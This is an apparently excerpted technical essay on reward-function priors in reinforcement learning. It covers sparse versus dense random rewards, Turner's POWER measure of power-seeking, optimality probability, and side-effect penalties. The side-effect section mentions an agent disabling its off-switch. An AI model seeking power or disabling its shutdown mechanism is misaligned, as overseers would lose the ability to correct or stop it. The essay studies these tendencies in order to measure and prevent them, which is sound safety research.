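- Small neural networks with random weights. These turn a description of the state into a number between −1 and 1, and similar states tend to get similar rewards.

The linear reward functions are sparse in features but not in states. For example, an agent whose only non-zero weight is on forward speed gets a non-zero reward whenever it moves forwards or backwards. The weights can also be too sparse. With ten features, they are all zero 35% of the time, which makes the agent indifferent to everything.

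The researchers tested the resulting agents with a simulated robot in a maze, and compared training on the mixture with training on each source alone. Higher scores are better:

| Training rewards | Reach a location | Move in a direction | Rewards from a noise generator | Follow a path | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals only | 66 | 7 | 24 | 8 | 26 |
| Linear functions only | 6 | 56 | 14 | 51 | 32 |
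| Neural networks only | 24 | −7 | 19 | 65 | 25 |
| All three | 49 | 55 | 21 | 64 | 47 |

An agent trained only on goal rewards was the best at reaching locations but poor at following paths, and the reverse was true of one trained only on neural-network rewards. Training on goals and linear functions together also averaged 47, so including the networks added almost nothing overall. Frans and colleagues call their choice of prior "somewhat ad hoc" and say it remains unclear whether an optimal and general one exists.

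### From a single goal to white noise

Ollivier shows that the scattered-goal prior connects the sparse and dense extremes. If the weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and c_k = 1/√k, the prior tends to white noise as k grows.

To see why, consider one state s. Each goal lands there with probability ρ(s), and if it does, it adds w_i/(ρ(s)√k) to the reward. The average square of this contribution is

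ρ(s) × 1/(ρ(s)² × k) = 1/(ρ(s) × k).

The sum of k goals has variance 1/ρ(s) at state s whatever k is, the same as white noise. Rewards at different states are also uncorrelated for every k, so k changes only the shape of the distribution. When k is small, the reward at s is nearly always zero and occasionally huge. When k is large, the reward is the sum of many small contributions, so it is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem.

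Rewards become dense only when the number of goals, k, is large compared with the number of states. With 100 equally common states, the expected share of states with any reward is 1% for k = 1, about 10% for k = 10, 63% for k = 100 and almost 100% for k = 1,000. The share grows more slowly than k because several goals can land on the same state. USS becomes dense sooner because it picks k different transitions. At k = N, every transition has a reward, and USS is the same as URS.

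Fageot, Uhlmann and Unser (2017) prove much more generally, in *Gaussian and Sparse Processes Are Limits of Generalized Poisson Processes*, that every noise in a large family, from Gaussian to heavy-tailed, is the limit of random impulses that become more frequent and weaker. The limit depends on the sizes of the impulses. If Ollivier's weights came from a Cauchy distribution and c_k were 1/k, the rewards would tend to independent Cauchy draws, and a few rewards would still dominate however many goals there were.

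### Scale and sign

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number does not change its optimal policies, but it can change a position's average value across reward functions. Suppose there are two equally likely reward functions. Under the first, position X has a value of 0.9 and position Y has 0.1. Under the second, X has 0.2 and Y has 0.8. X has the higher average, 0.55 against 0.45. If we multiply the second reward function by ten, the averages become 1.45 for X and 4.05 for Y. This kind of rescaling can therefore change POWER, which averages optimal values, but not the probability that an action is optimal.

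Scale also matters when an agent is unsure of its reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that such an agent does best, on average, by following the optimal policy for the mean of the possible reward functions. Multiplying one of those functions by ten makes its contribution to the mean ten times as large.

If a prior mixes different values of k, the scale of the expected reward can vary unintentionally. Suppose a patient agent can settle on any of 40 options. If one option has a reward drawn uniformly from [−1, 1] and the rest have 0, the agent can expect 0.25 per step. If all 40 have rewards drawn this way, it can expect about 0.95. An average over both cases mostly reflects the dense case.

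The sign matters most when rewards are very sparse. A single reward drawn from [−1, 1] is negative half the time, and the agent then only has to avoid one transition. Xu, Ngo and Soto experiment with environments of 10 states and 4 actions, which have 40 transitions and about a million policies. If one transition has a negative reward and the rest have zero, every policy that avoids that transition is optimal. These make up three quarters of all policies, so picking one of them at random is almost the same as choosing actions at random.

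This affects a claim by Xu, Ngo and Soto about k = 1. Their coherence score divides a policy's probability under random rewards by its probability under random actions. They expect many policies to score 0 at k = 1, arguing that most policies are not optimal for any very sparse reward function. That is plausible for positive rewards, but any policy is optimal for a penalty on an action it never takes. In their environments, such penalties alone give every policy a score of at least 0.5. The problem shrinks quickly as k grows, since the chance that all k rewards are negative is 1/2^k. Under USS with 40 transitions, all the rewards are negative in only about 2.5% of draws.

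Ollivier's single-goal prior avoids penalties because its reward is always positive. The scattered version with normally distributed weights produces a penalty instead of a goal half the time at k = 1. Giving every goal a weight of 1 would solve this. As k grows, the rewards would then approach white noise plus a constant that is the same in every state and so doesn't affect the optimal policies.

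### How many rewards to draw

With N = 40, USS gives k = 1 a probability of 1/40. Another natural rule treats every subset of transitions as equally likely, which is the same as tossing a fair coin for each transition. Of the 2^40 subsets, 40 contain exactly one transition, so k = 1 has probability 40/2^40, or about one in 27 billion. The chance that at most four transitions have rewards is 10% under USS and about one in 11 million under the coin-toss rule.

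Both rules give rewards to about half the transitions on average, so the average does not show this difference. Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, analyse the same choice in statistics, where a researcher must decide which of m possible variables belong in a model. Weighting all subsets equally gives an average of m/2 variables with a standard deviation of √m/2. For 40 transitions that is 20 plus or minus about 3, so the rule almost never produces a sparse reward function. Weighting all sizes equally gives each variable the same one-half chance of inclusion but makes every total from 0 to m equally likely.

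In one simulation, only 10 of 100 variables had a real effect. Giving equal weight to each subset of variables led to 10 of the 90 irrelevant variables being included, while giving equal weight to each subset size led to none being included.

USS is therefore not an i.i.d. prior, even though it treats all transitions alike. If one transition has a reward, the probability that another does rises from about one half to two thirds, because k is then more likely to be large. Results that assume i.i.d. rewards don't automatically apply to USS.

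Xu, Ngo and Soto say they are unsure how best to draw k, and mention favouring low values. Making the probability proportional to 1/k, for example, would raise the chance of k = 1 from 2.5% to about 23%. Rewarding a fixed share of transitions has a different drawback, because the number of goals grows with the environment. At 1%, an agent has one rewarded transition in an environment with 100 transitions. In an environment with 10,000, it has 100 and may have far more to trade off.

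## When a dense random reward acts like a single goal

The statement that sparse rewards "dominate" random reward functions could mean that most random reward functions are sparse, that dense reward functions lead to the same behaviour as sparse ones, or that one reward in a dense function tends to be larger than all the others combined.

The claim about probability is false for the usual dense priors. An i.i.d. prior is *continuous* if no single value has positive probability, as with uniform or Gaussian draws. Under such a prior, the chance that any reward is exactly zero is zero, so exactly sparse reward functions have probability zero. Nearly sparse ones are also very rare. With ten states and uniform rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that at least nine rewards fall below 0.1 is about one in 110 million.

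A dense random reward function can lead to the same behaviour as a single goal, because a sparse reward function can share its optimal policy with many dense ones. If a single-goal reward has only one optimal policy, that policy stays optimal under small enough changes to all the rewards, so a region of dense reward functions around the sparse one leads to the same behaviour. How often a dense random reward acts like a single goal depends on how much of the prior's probability lies in these regions.

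### Settling in the best state

Take a deterministic environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, every state has a self-loop, and rewards attach to states. There are finitely many states, so an agent with a fixed policy must eventually return to a state it has already visited. From then on it repeats the same cycle forever. If the cycle consists of k states with rewards r₁, …, r_k, the agent's long-run average reward is

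(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k)/k ≤ the highest reward in the cycle ≤ the highest reward in the environment.

Unless there are ties, the average reward equals the highest reward only if the agent settles in the best state. It can get there because the environment is connected, and it can stay because of the self-loop. An agent that settles anywhere else gives up some reward at every later step, while one that travels to the best state gives up only a limited amount on the way. A sufficiently patient agent therefore goes to the best state and stays there, as it would if that state had a reward of 1 and every other state had a reward of 0.

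In this kind of environment, even an impatient agent ends up staying in one state, though it may not be the best one overall. When an agent going round a cycle reaches the best state in that cycle, staying there is at least as good as going round again, whatever the discount rate.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves that, for continuous i.i.d. priors and in the limit of perfect patience, an agent's expected average reward equals the expected maximum of all n draws if and only if the agent can reach every state with probability 1 and every state has a self-loop. If a state lacks a self-loop, it will sometimes have the highest reward, but the agent can't stay there to collect it at every step.

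A dense random reward leads to exactly the same distribution of optimal behaviour as a single random goal when every state is one step from every other. With ten states, a formula from Turner gives 8,877,691 different paths that an agent with a fixed policy could follow from a given start. Only ten of them can be uniquely optimal, those that go straight to one of the ten states and stay there. Under a continuous i.i.d. prior, these ten are equally likely to be optimal. A single-goal prior that picks its goal uniformly gives the same ten paths the same probabilities, at every discount rate above zero. Optimal behaviour in this environment is therefore no evidence of whether the rewards were sparse or dense.

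The same reasoning explains the earlier result for the hub environment, because the agent can stay only in the terminal states and can reach all of them from the start.

### The same destination by a different route

If the best state is several steps away, the two agents may take different routes. An agent with a single goal takes a shortest path. Turner proves that this agent's optimal policy in a deterministic environment doesn't depend on the discount rate.

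With dense rewards, the agent's choice of route also depends on the states it passes through. At each step before arrival, it loses the difference between the best reward and the reward of its current state. As γ approaches 1, the agent picks the route with the smallest total loss. Suppose the best state has a reward of 0.9, the short route passes through one state with a reward of 0, and the long route passes through two states with rewards of 0.8 each. The agent would lose 0.9 on the short route and 0.2 on the long one, so it takes the long one. If the three rewards along the way are drawn uniformly between 0 and the best reward, the long route is better in one case out of six. An agent that maximises its average reward over an infinite future, instead of a discounted total, is indifferent between the routes.

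The two agents also differ in how much they lose when their best state is blocked. Suppose there are ten states, and the dense agent's reward for each is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the best state is blocked, the dense agent moves to the second-best, and its reward per step falls from 10/11 to 9/11 on average. The single-goal agent loses all its reward and becomes indifferent between the remaining states. Two agents that behave identically while the best state is open could therefore give up very different amounts to keep it open.

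### How patient the agent has to be

The n uniform draws divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps of equal expected length, so the expected gap between the best two draws is 1/(n + 1). With ten states, this is about 0.09 per step. Staying forever in the best state instead of the second best therefore adds an expected discounted reward of 0.09/(1 − γ), which is about 0.9 at γ = 0.9 and about 9 at γ = 0.99. The agent has to weigh this gain against the rewards it gives up on the way to the best state.

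Suppose the agent is sitting in a state with reward b. The best state, with reward a, is d steps away, and each state in between has reward r. Comparing the two discounted totals shows that the agent should leave when

γ^(d−1) > (b − r)/(a − r).

For ten uniform draws, the expected values are 10/11 for the best reward, 9/11 for the second best, and 4.5/11 for the average of the rest. With these numbers the right side is about 0.82, which gives the following thresholds:

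| Steps from the second-best state to the best | Discount rate above which the agent leaves |
|---|---|
| 1 | any |
| 2 | 0.818 |
| 3 | 0.905 |
| 5 | 0.951 |
| 9 | 0.975 |

At γ = 0.9, this typical agent gives up the second-best state only if the best one is at most two steps away. At γ = 0.99, it would cross the whole environment to reach the best state.

With ten states, however, the gap between the best two rewards is below 0.01 in about 10% of draws, and the agent then needs far more patience. An example in Turner's thesis shows that no discount rate below 1 is enough for every reward function. The agent can settle in a neighbouring state with reward b, or pass through a state with reward 0 to reach one with reward 1. It picks the neighbouring state whenever b is greater than γ, which can happen for any γ below 1.

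For three states in a row, the probability has a simple formula. Suppose each state has a self-loop and the rewards are independent uniform draws. The optimal policy is the same as that of a single-goal agent unless the middle state is the worst, which happens a third of the time. In that case, an agent at the second-best end has to cross the worst state to reach the best one, and stays where it is with probability 1 − γ. So

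P(the policy matches a single goal) = 1 − (1 − γ)/3 = (2 + γ)/3.

A dense random reward acts like a single goal in 67% of cases when the agent has almost no patience (γ near 0), 97% at γ = 0.9 and 99.7% at γ = 0.99. In the remaining cases, the policy has two states where the agent can stop, and the agent's starting position determines which one it reaches.

An agent with almost no patience moves to whichever neighbouring state has a higher reward and stops when neither does. Longer rows have more states where it stops. A row of ten states has about 3.7 of them on average, so the agent behaves as if it had three or four separate goals.

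In a larger environment, the agent must be more patient to act as if it had a single goal, because the best rewards are closer together. With 1,000 states and γ = 0.99, being in the best state instead of the second best adds only about 0.1 to the total reward, while passing through a single mediocre state loses about 0.5. A single-goal agent would travel any distance to its goal, but this agent will often settle in a nearby state that is almost as good as the best, so where it ends up can depend heavily on where it starts.

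### Where the match weakens

Suppose there are no self-loops, so the agent can move from any of ten states to any other but can't stay where it is. A patient agent with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 alternates between the best two states, for an average reward of about 0.86, compared with 0.91 if it could stay in the best one. It acts as if it had two goals. A single-goal agent would return to its goal every second step but wouldn't care where it went in between.

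Some states may lack self-loops. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the agent can stay in one state or alternate between it and a second state that has no self-loop. Alternating is better whenever the second state has the higher reward, which happens with probability 1/2 under an i.i.d. prior.

A single state matters less in a longer loop. Suppose a patient agent must choose between two separate loops of k states each, with rewards drawn uniformly at random. The loop containing the best single state is the better loop with probability 5/6 for k = 2, about 65% for k = 10 and about 55% for k = 100. Turner notes that finding which loops are most likely to be optimal generally means comparing the highest of several averages of random draws, and that there is no simple rule for this.

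If each transition has its own random reward, the highest reward may not be on a self-loop. Suppose an environment has ten states and 40 transitions, like the small ones of Xu and Rivera, and each state has exactly one self-loop. The highest reward is then on a self-loop only a quarter of the time.

Longer cycles can then have a higher average reward than the best self-loop. If there are ten states, with a transition from each state to every state, including itself, and each transition's reward is uniform between 0 and 1, the expected reward of the best self-loop is 10/11. The expected number of cycles whose average reward is at least 10/11 is 0.74 for cycles of two steps, 0.81 for three steps and 0.92 for four. So a patient agent will often go round a cycle of several good transitions instead of staying in one state. An agent with a single rewarded transition may also have to go round a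 cycle, but it takes the shortest one that includes that transition.

**One-off rewards.** In the earlier argument, the best state dominates because the agent can collect its reward at every step. Suppose the environment instead contains ten coins, each with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent can pick up each coin only once. A patient agent collects all ten, which are worth 5 in total on average. The most valuable coin is worth about 0.91 on average, or 18% of that total. Patience here makes the agent less like one with a single goal, since an agent that values only one coin can stop after picking it up.

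Random transitions alone do little harm if the agent can keep trying, because Turner's condition requires only that it eventually reach the best state with probability 1. Irreversible failures matter more. Suppose the agent can either settle in the second-best of ten states or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and otherwise traps it in a mediocre one. An agent that cares only about the best state gambles however small p is. With the typical uniform rewards used above, the dense agent gambles only if p is above 0.82. This is the same threshold as for γ when the best state is two steps away, because one extra step of delay multiplies the later rewards by γ, just as a gamble multiplies them by p.

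Random transitions can also make a single-goal agent's policy depend on its discount factor γ. In another of Turner's examples, the agent can either take a 50% chance of reaching its goal immediately or reach it for certain one step later. It takes the gamble if γ is below 1/2.

### When one reward outweighs the rest

In the argument about settling, the best reward only needs to be slightly higher than the second best, because the agent can collect the difference forever. Under a heavy-tailed prior, a dense reward can also act like a single goal because one draw may be so large that the others hardly matter, even when added together.

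The chance of this depends greatly on the distribution. The table gives the probability that the largest of several positive draws exceeds the sum of all the others:

| Distribution of each reward | 10 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1 in 363,000 | practically zero |
| Exponential | 2% | practically zero |
| 1/Z², where Z is a standard normal draw | 70% | 64% |

The uniform and exponential distributions lose the effect as the number of draws grows. The third distribution keeps it because its tail is extremely heavy. More generally, suppose the probability that a draw exceeds x shrinks in proportion to x^(−α) for large x. If α is below 1, the chance that one draw outweighs the rest combined tends to sin(πα)/(πα) as the number of draws grows. The third distribution has α = 1/2, which gives 2/π, or about 64%. If α is 1 or more, the chance tends to zero. The size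 of a Cauchy draw has α = 1, so with many states a single Cauchy reward will rarely outweigh the rest combined.

A heavy tail also reduces the patience the agent needs. The best of ten uniform rewards is typically only about 8% larger than the second best, whereas with 1/Z² the best is typically about four times as large. At γ = 0.9, the agent with 1/Z² rewards should accept up to 13 extra steps to reach the best state instead of the second best, if the rewards on the way are negligible. With the typical uniform rewards above, it would accept only one.

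This effect doesn't depend on self-loops or repeated rewards. If the coins in the earlier example had values drawn from 1/Z², there would be a 70% chance that the best coin was worth more than the other nine combined. An agent with time to reach only a few coins would then plan its trip around the best one. The effect can also occur with rewards on transitions, since it depends only on the sizes of the rewards.

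However, under a symmetric heavy-tailed prior, the extreme draw is a penalty half the time, as with a single reward drawn from [−1, 1]. If the agent can easily avoid the penalized state, its destination depends on the largest positive reward. If the penalized state lies on the path to every other state, avoiding it may be the agent's main goal.

### Ollivier's narrow features

A result by Ollivier on zero-shot reinforcement learning looks like another case of dense rewards turning sparse. The agent in this setting summarises the reward function in a few numbers, then follows a policy it has learned for that summary. Each number comes from a *feature*, a function that assigns a weight to each state. The agent multiplies each state's reward by its weight and averages the results. The features are trained to maximise average performance over a prior on reward functions.

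Ollivier analyses an agent that has one feature and can jump directly to any state. Under any Gaussian prior, the best feature is zero at all but two states, with a large positive weight at one and a large negative weight at the other. In effect, the agent compares the rewards at those two states and goes to the one with the higher reward. It ignores the rewards everywhere else, even though the prior gives every state a reward.

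The cause is a feedback loop in training. The agent goes to the state with the highest weight when the summary number is positive, and to the state with the lowest weight when it is negative. Because the agent visits those two states, training raises the highest weight and lowers the lowest. This makes the agent even more likely to visit them, and the other weights become negligible by comparison.

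Ollivier points out that the same analysis approximately holds for an agent that can't jump between states, as long as it can reach any state and stay there, and γ is close to 1. Travel then takes up only a small share of the agent's discounted time, proportional to 1 − γ. The effect also persists under a smoother Gaussian prior, but the smoothness changes which two states the agent looks at. If nearby states have similar rewards, checking two distant ones provides more information.

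Like the settling effect, Ollivier's result depends on the agent being able to go to one state and stay there, so that the rewards along the way hardly matter. But the sparsity in Ollivier's result is in the features, and it arises because the agent can keep only one number about the reward. Suppose there are ten equally common states with independent Gaussian rewards. An agent that knows all ten rewards always goes to the best state and gets, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The one-feature agent gets about 0.56 and goes to the best state only 20% of the time. So the result doesn't show that a dense reward function is equivalent to a sparse one.

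Sparse priors have the opposite effect on features. If the reward is at a single random state, a feature that is zero almost everywhere will usually miss it. The agent needs a feature that distinguishes all possible goals, for instance by giving each state a different weight. Ollivier therefore sees narrow features as a possible sign that a Gaussian prior poorly matches the tasks people care about. This is one reason to mix priors.

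Another remedy is to change what the agent maximises. Ollivier considers penalising the variance of performance across reward functions, so that the agent avoids doing very badly on some of them. For white noise, this is equivalent to penalising policies that concentrate their visits on a few states. The agent therefore settles in one state partly because it maximises expected reward with no penalty for risk.

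## Measuring power under different priors

A patient agent that settles in the best state it can reach collects the highest of several random rewards. The more states it can reach, the higher that reward tends to be. POWER turns this into a score for each state. Turner and colleagues start from the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The prior supplies the goals, and the optimal value of a state expresses how well the agent can achieve each goal from there. The definition is

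POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over the prior of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the optimal value of state s under the reward function R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent collects whatever it does next. The remaining rewards start one step later, so each carries at least one factor of γ, and dividing by γ removes it. As in the earlier hub calculation, multiplying by 1 − γ turns the discounted total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

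Turner and colleagues work out three cases for independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A terminal state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, it gets the better of two draws, and POWER is 2/3. The third case is the earlier example in which the second state has no self-loop. Half the time the current state has the higher reward, and the agent stays. Otherwise it alternates, starting with the better state. The better and worse of two draws average 2/3 and 1/3, which gives

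½ × 2/3 + ½ × (2/3 + γ/3)/(1 + γ) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

This is close to 2/3 for a very impatient agent, 0.59 at γ = 0.9, and 0.58 in the limit of perfect patience.

An i.i.d. prior never gives the terminal state more POWER than the other two states, unlike a prior that rewards only the terminal state. Turner proves that under an i.i.d. prior, a state's POWER is at least the average of one draw, which is the POWER of a terminal state, and at most the expected maximum of one draw per state. Within those limits, different i.i.d. priors can still give very different results.

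### From one option to ten

In the hub environment, the hub's POWER is the expected maximum of m draws, one for each terminal state beyond it, at every discount rate. With m = 1 it equals the POWER of shutdown. If F(x) is the probability that one reward is at most x, all m rewards are at most x with probability F(x)^m, so for non-negative rewards

POWER(hub) = the integral of 1 − F(x)^m over all x from 0 upwards.

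The expected maximum of m independent rewards is m/(m + 1) for a uniform prior on [0, 1] and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m for an exponential prior with mean 1. For a sparse prior that gives each state a reward of 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, it is 1 − 0.99^m. The power law in the table has rewards of at least 1, which exceed x with probability 1/x².

| Prior | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 10 | m = 100 | Ten options relative to one |
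|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.8 times |
| Exponential | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.93 | 5.19 | 2.9 times |
| Power law | 2.00 | 2.67 | 5.68 | 17.7 | 2.8 times |
| Sparse | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.096 | 0.63 | 9.6 times |

Under the uniform prior, the first few options provide most of the possible reward. The first option is worth 0.5, the second adds 0.17, and the tenth adds only 0.009, bringing the expected reward to 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. Under the sparse prior, any given option is probably worthless, and a new one raises the expected reward unless the agent already has a rewarded state. The tenth option therefore adds 91% as much as the first. This is also about 0.009, but it is a much larger fraction of the first option's value, which is 0.01 under the sparse prior and 0.5 under the uniform prior.

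POWER also levels off under the sparse prior, but only with more options. The agent needs 69 options for an even chance of finding a reward, and with 1,000 it is almost certain to find one. Whether a prior counts as sparse here therefore depends on the number of options as well as the share of states with rewards. Under the exponential prior, POWER has no upper limit, and every tenfold increase in m eventually adds about 2.3 to it. Under the power law, the same increase eventually multiplies POWER by about 3.2.

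POWER can be infinite when the reward distribution has a very heavy tail. Turner and colleagues require rewards to lie within fixed bounds, which guarantees that the average is finite. The average is also finite for the exponential and the power law above, but the 1/Z² distribution and the absolute value of a Cauchy draw both have an infinite mean, so even shutdown would have infinite POWER. Capping the rewards at some large value makes POWER finite, but the result then depends on the cap. As the cap rises, the POWER of ten options approaches ten times that of one, much as under a sparse prior.

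If rewards are independent but some states tend to have higher ones, POWER gives those states more weight. In one of Turner's examples, the agent can choose among three states. Two have uniform rewards, and the third's reward is distributed like the larger of two uniform draws. POWER is 4/5, the same as if the agent could choose among four states with uniform rewards.

The prior also affects how much power an agent gains by learning. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with five terminal states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one action among an astronomically large number. They define a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows for each reward function. For a patient agent that knows how to reach only three of the states, this is the expected maximum of three draws from the prior. For one that can reach all five, it is the expected maximum of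 five. Learning the last two routes raises POWER by 11% under the uniform prior, from 0.75 to 0.83, and by 65% under the sparse prior, from 0.030 to 0.049.

### Counting options

Under a single-goal prior, POWER is proportional to the number of options the agent has. Suppose an environment has n states and the prior puts a reward of 1 on one of them at random. If the hub has m options, its POWER is m/n. Growing the environment from 100 states to 1,000 by adding states that the agent can't reach from the hub cuts the hub's POWER to a tenth, even though the agent's options there are the same. Under an i.i.d. prior, the extra states would make no difference. Ollivier's version of the single-goal prior avoids the problem if all states are equally common, because the reward is then n instead of 1 and the hub's POWER is m.

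An older measure, *empowerment*, also counts options. In a deterministic environment, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a set number of steps. Turner and colleagues object that the number of steps is arbitrary, and that in some environments empowerment keeps changing as that number increases. In the hub environment, POWER under an exponential prior grows almost like the natural logarithm of m. Choosing whether to measure power with a count, a logarithm or a score that soon levels off is therefore partly choosing a prior.

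### What a comparison can support

The ratios in the table also depend on where zero is on the reward scale. Turner proves that multiplying all rewards by a positive number and then adding a constant changes POWER in the same way. Lowering every reward in the power-law prior by 1 changes no optimal policy in these environments, but it raises the ratio of POWER with ten options to POWER with one from 2.8 to 4.7. Under a uniform prior on [−1, 1], POWER is 0 with one option and 0.82 with ten, so the ratio is undefined. A statement like "this position gives the agent twice as much power" is therefore meaningful only if the reward scale has a meaningful zero.

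Ratios of differences are safer, because the scale and the zero cancel out. For example, with ten options the agent already gets 83% of the gain from having 100 options instead of one under the uniform prior, 46% under the exponential, 23% under the power law and 14% under the sparse prior. The priors therefore differ in more than their units.

The choice of prior can even reverse how two actions rank in POWER-seeking. Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to higher expected POWER at the next state. Suppose a safe action leads to a hub with three terminal states, and a gamble leads with equal probability to a hub with one terminal state or a hub with ten. Under the uniform prior, the safe action scores 0.75 and the gamble 0.70. Under the sparse prior, the safe action scores 0.030 and the gamble 0.053. The ranking reverses even though both priors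 are i.i.d. and favour more options over fewer.

Averaging over several priors is only a partial remedy. Turner shows that the POWER of a mixture of priors is the weighted average of the separate scores. An equal mixture of the uniform and sparse priors gives 0.255 for one option and 0.502 for ten. The ratio between these scores is 2.0, close to the uniform prior's 1.8, because the uniform prior's scores are much larger than the sparse prior's.

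Small errors in the prior can also matter more when rewards are sparse. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and two priors never differ by more than 0.01 in the probability they give to any event, Turner's bound implies that their POWER scores differ by at most 0.01. That difference is negligible next to shutdown's POWER of 0.5 under the uniform prior, but as large as its entire POWER under the sparse prior. Sampling error can also matter more under the sparse prior. If we estimate POWER by drawing reward functions, solving each one and averaging the results, Turner's error bound implies that about 18,000 draws are enough to get within 0.01 of the true value with 95% confidence. Estimating shutdown's POWER to the same relative precision takes about 300 times as many draws under the sparse prior as under the uniform one, because 99% of the sparse draws give shutdown a reward of zero.

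Turner proves that if the agent can get from every state to every other, all states have the same POWER in the limit of perfect patience, whatever the prior. In such environments, states differ in POWER only because the agent is impatient. The prior matters most for irreversible choices, such as shutdown, and for comparisons between separate environments.

Anyone reporting POWER should therefore give the full prior, including the range of the rewards and the share of states that have any reward. The POWER of a terminal state under the same prior is a useful baseline, and differences from it are easier to interpret than raw ratios. When comparing environments, it would make sense to repeat the calculation with at least one bounded dense prior and one sparse prior, and to report any change in the ranking.

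### Side-effect penalties

Random rewards also have a practical use in preventing side effects. An agent rewarded only for crossing a room may break things on the way. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, propose a penalty for actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the optimal value for auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

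R(s, a) − λ × [sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] / [sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅)],

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gains in ability count as well as losses, so the agent also pays for disabling its off-switch.

In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues drew each state's auxiliary reward uniformly between 0 and 1. They used 30 reward functions by default, but five were enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck. They take this as evidence that optimal values are correlated across reward functions. Density probably helped too. Five single-goal functions cover at most five states, but a dense reward function covers every state, so even one draw can reflect the loss of many different options.

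*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, describes a related method that does use single-goal rewards. The method measures how easily the agent can reach each state, using a reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise. It needs one such reward for every state, which takes a lot of computation in large environments. *Low impact agency* (2023) writes both methods as one formula with different reward sets, weights and treatments of gains.

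Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli compared the two methods in five grid worlds. Their own passed all five tests and relative reachability passed three. The density of the rewards doesn't seem to explain the gap. A version of their method with the same dense rewards failed the off-switch test when it penalised only losses, as relative reachability does. Another version failed a different test when it compared outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, which relative reachability also does. They expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with their design choices, but they didn't test this.

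Even if both kinds of reward can pass such tests, they can produce very different penalties. Suppose a patient agent can reach ten terminal states, and an action would destroy one of them. Before multiplying by λ, the penalty is 1% with a large set of uniform auxiliary rewards and 9.6% with the sparse prior. If the action would destroy nine of the ten, the penalties are 45% and 90%. Changing λ can't make the two priors agree, because the sparse penalty is nearly ten times the uniform one in the first case but only twice as large in the second. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) criticises the original method for offering no principled way to choose λ for a given safety target. Any such rule would have to take the auxiliary prior into account.

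The penalty also depends on where the reward scale puts zero. If the uniform rewards ran from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the penalty for destroying one state would fall from 1% to about 0.5%, because the added 1 increases the denominator but cancels in the numerator. Dividing by the penalty for some mild action instead would remove this effect.

Independent random rewards for every state are impractical in large environments, where an agent would need an enormous amount of experience to learn their values. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the penalty in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which an agent can disturb living patterns of cells. The penalty used a single auxiliary reward, and the source of that reward affected the results. On one task, a reward produced by a neural network that had learned to compress the agent's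 observations into one number cut side effects to 28% of those of an agent without the penalty, while a random projection of the observations worked much less well. On a harder task with randomly appearing cells, the learned reward cut side effects to 39% and the random projection to 52%.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) connects these penalties to POWER. In its model, an assistant acts for a while before its designer reveals the true reward function, which comes from a known prior. The best policy balances the expected reward in the meantime against the POWER of the state the assistant is in when it learns the true reward function. If all states have the same expected reward, as under an i.i.d. prior, only POWER matters. An assistant facing the earlier choice between three certain options and a gamble on one or ten would therefore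 take the three options under the uniform prior and the gamble under the sparse one.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli also tested whether the side-effect penalty prepares an agent for goals it learns later, by switching the agent to a new reward function after ten steps. Across 1,000 uniform random reward functions, the penalised agent did better than an unpenalised one 78% of the time in the crate world, but only 49% of the time in a world where it had to avoid bumping into a person. In both worlds, it did far better on a hand-written reward function that punished the side effect, as its designers intended, and only slightly worse on the negative of that function. They think existing penalties are reasonably insensitive to the prior over true goals, but call for more theory on this. The only random goals in their test came from the same uniform prior as the auxiliary rewards, so the test doesn't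 measure how the penalty would do if the true goals were random and sparse.

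## Claims about what most reward functions favour

Whether an action is usually optimal depends on the prior, just as POWER does. Turner and colleagues define the *optimality probability* of an action, written P_D(s, a, γ), as the probability that some optimal policy takes action a in state s when the reward function is drawn from the prior D. Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left is optimal with probability 1 if D always puts the only reward on the next state to the left, and with probability 0 if D always puts it on the next state to the right. Turner and colleagues still claim that in certain environments most reward functions favour one action over the other. They support this claim by counting permutations, so they don't have to choose a particular D.

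### Counting permutations

The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions produced by permuting which state gets which reward. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a version of Pac-Man that has three endings: a ghost kills the player, or the player survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so staying alive is optimal for two thirds of the orbit. The fraction is the same for any three different rewards, whether they are 10, 9.9 and 9.8 or 1,000, 0.01 and 0.

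A prior also has an orbit, made up of all the priors that result from permuting the states. For two quantities f and g that depend on the prior, Turner and colleagues write f ≥most g if, for every prior D,

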